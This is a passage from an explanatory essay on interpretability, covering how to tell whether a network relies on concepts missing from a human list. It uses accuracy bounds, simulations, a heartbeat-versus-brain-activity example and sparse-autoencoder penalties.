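The measure can only detect a missing concept if that concept varies in the data. In the simulation, depth conflicted with the two distances because the treasures lay at many depths. If all of them had been on the surface, depth would have had no effect, and the flat-Earth believer's two concepts would have seemed complete.

A simpler warning sign is a loss of accuracy when a model has to rely on the human list. Parisini and colleagues derive the best possible accuracy for a simplified model in which all the quantities follow normal distributions and the answer is "yes" when a weighted sum of them is positive. If S is the part of that sum's variance that the listed concepts can predict, and N is the rest, the accuracy is

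½ + (1/π) arctan √(S/N).

If S and N are equal, this is 75%. In 600 simulated datasets, models restricted to the listed concepts averaged between 70% and 78%, depending on how the listed and unlisted concepts were related. Unrestricted networks averaged about 94%. A gap this large is good evidence that the list is missing something, although it doesn't identify what.

But an unlisted concept adds to N only if the listed ones don't predict it. Suppose doctors list brain activity and a network relies on heartbeat. In records from before ventilators, each predicts the other perfectly, so the doctors' list loses no accuracy. The two concepts also have the same relationships to everything else in those records, so the frustration measure would not detect a difference. Both checks would therefore miss a concept that matches the human one on all familiar cases and differs only on new ones.

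The sparse autoencoder probably wouldn't separate them either. Suppose heartbeat and brain activity have directions at right angles, and both are always present to the same degree. Two dictionary directions with a weight of 1 each would add 2 to the penalty. A single direction halfway between them would reconstruct the activations equally well with a weight of √2, or about 1.41, so training favours one direction for both.

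A broader collection of records would help. Researchers know which records to add for heartbeat and brain activity, but for the pattern in the blood they could only make the collection as varied as possible and hope it included some patients who had taken a drug that separates the two halves.
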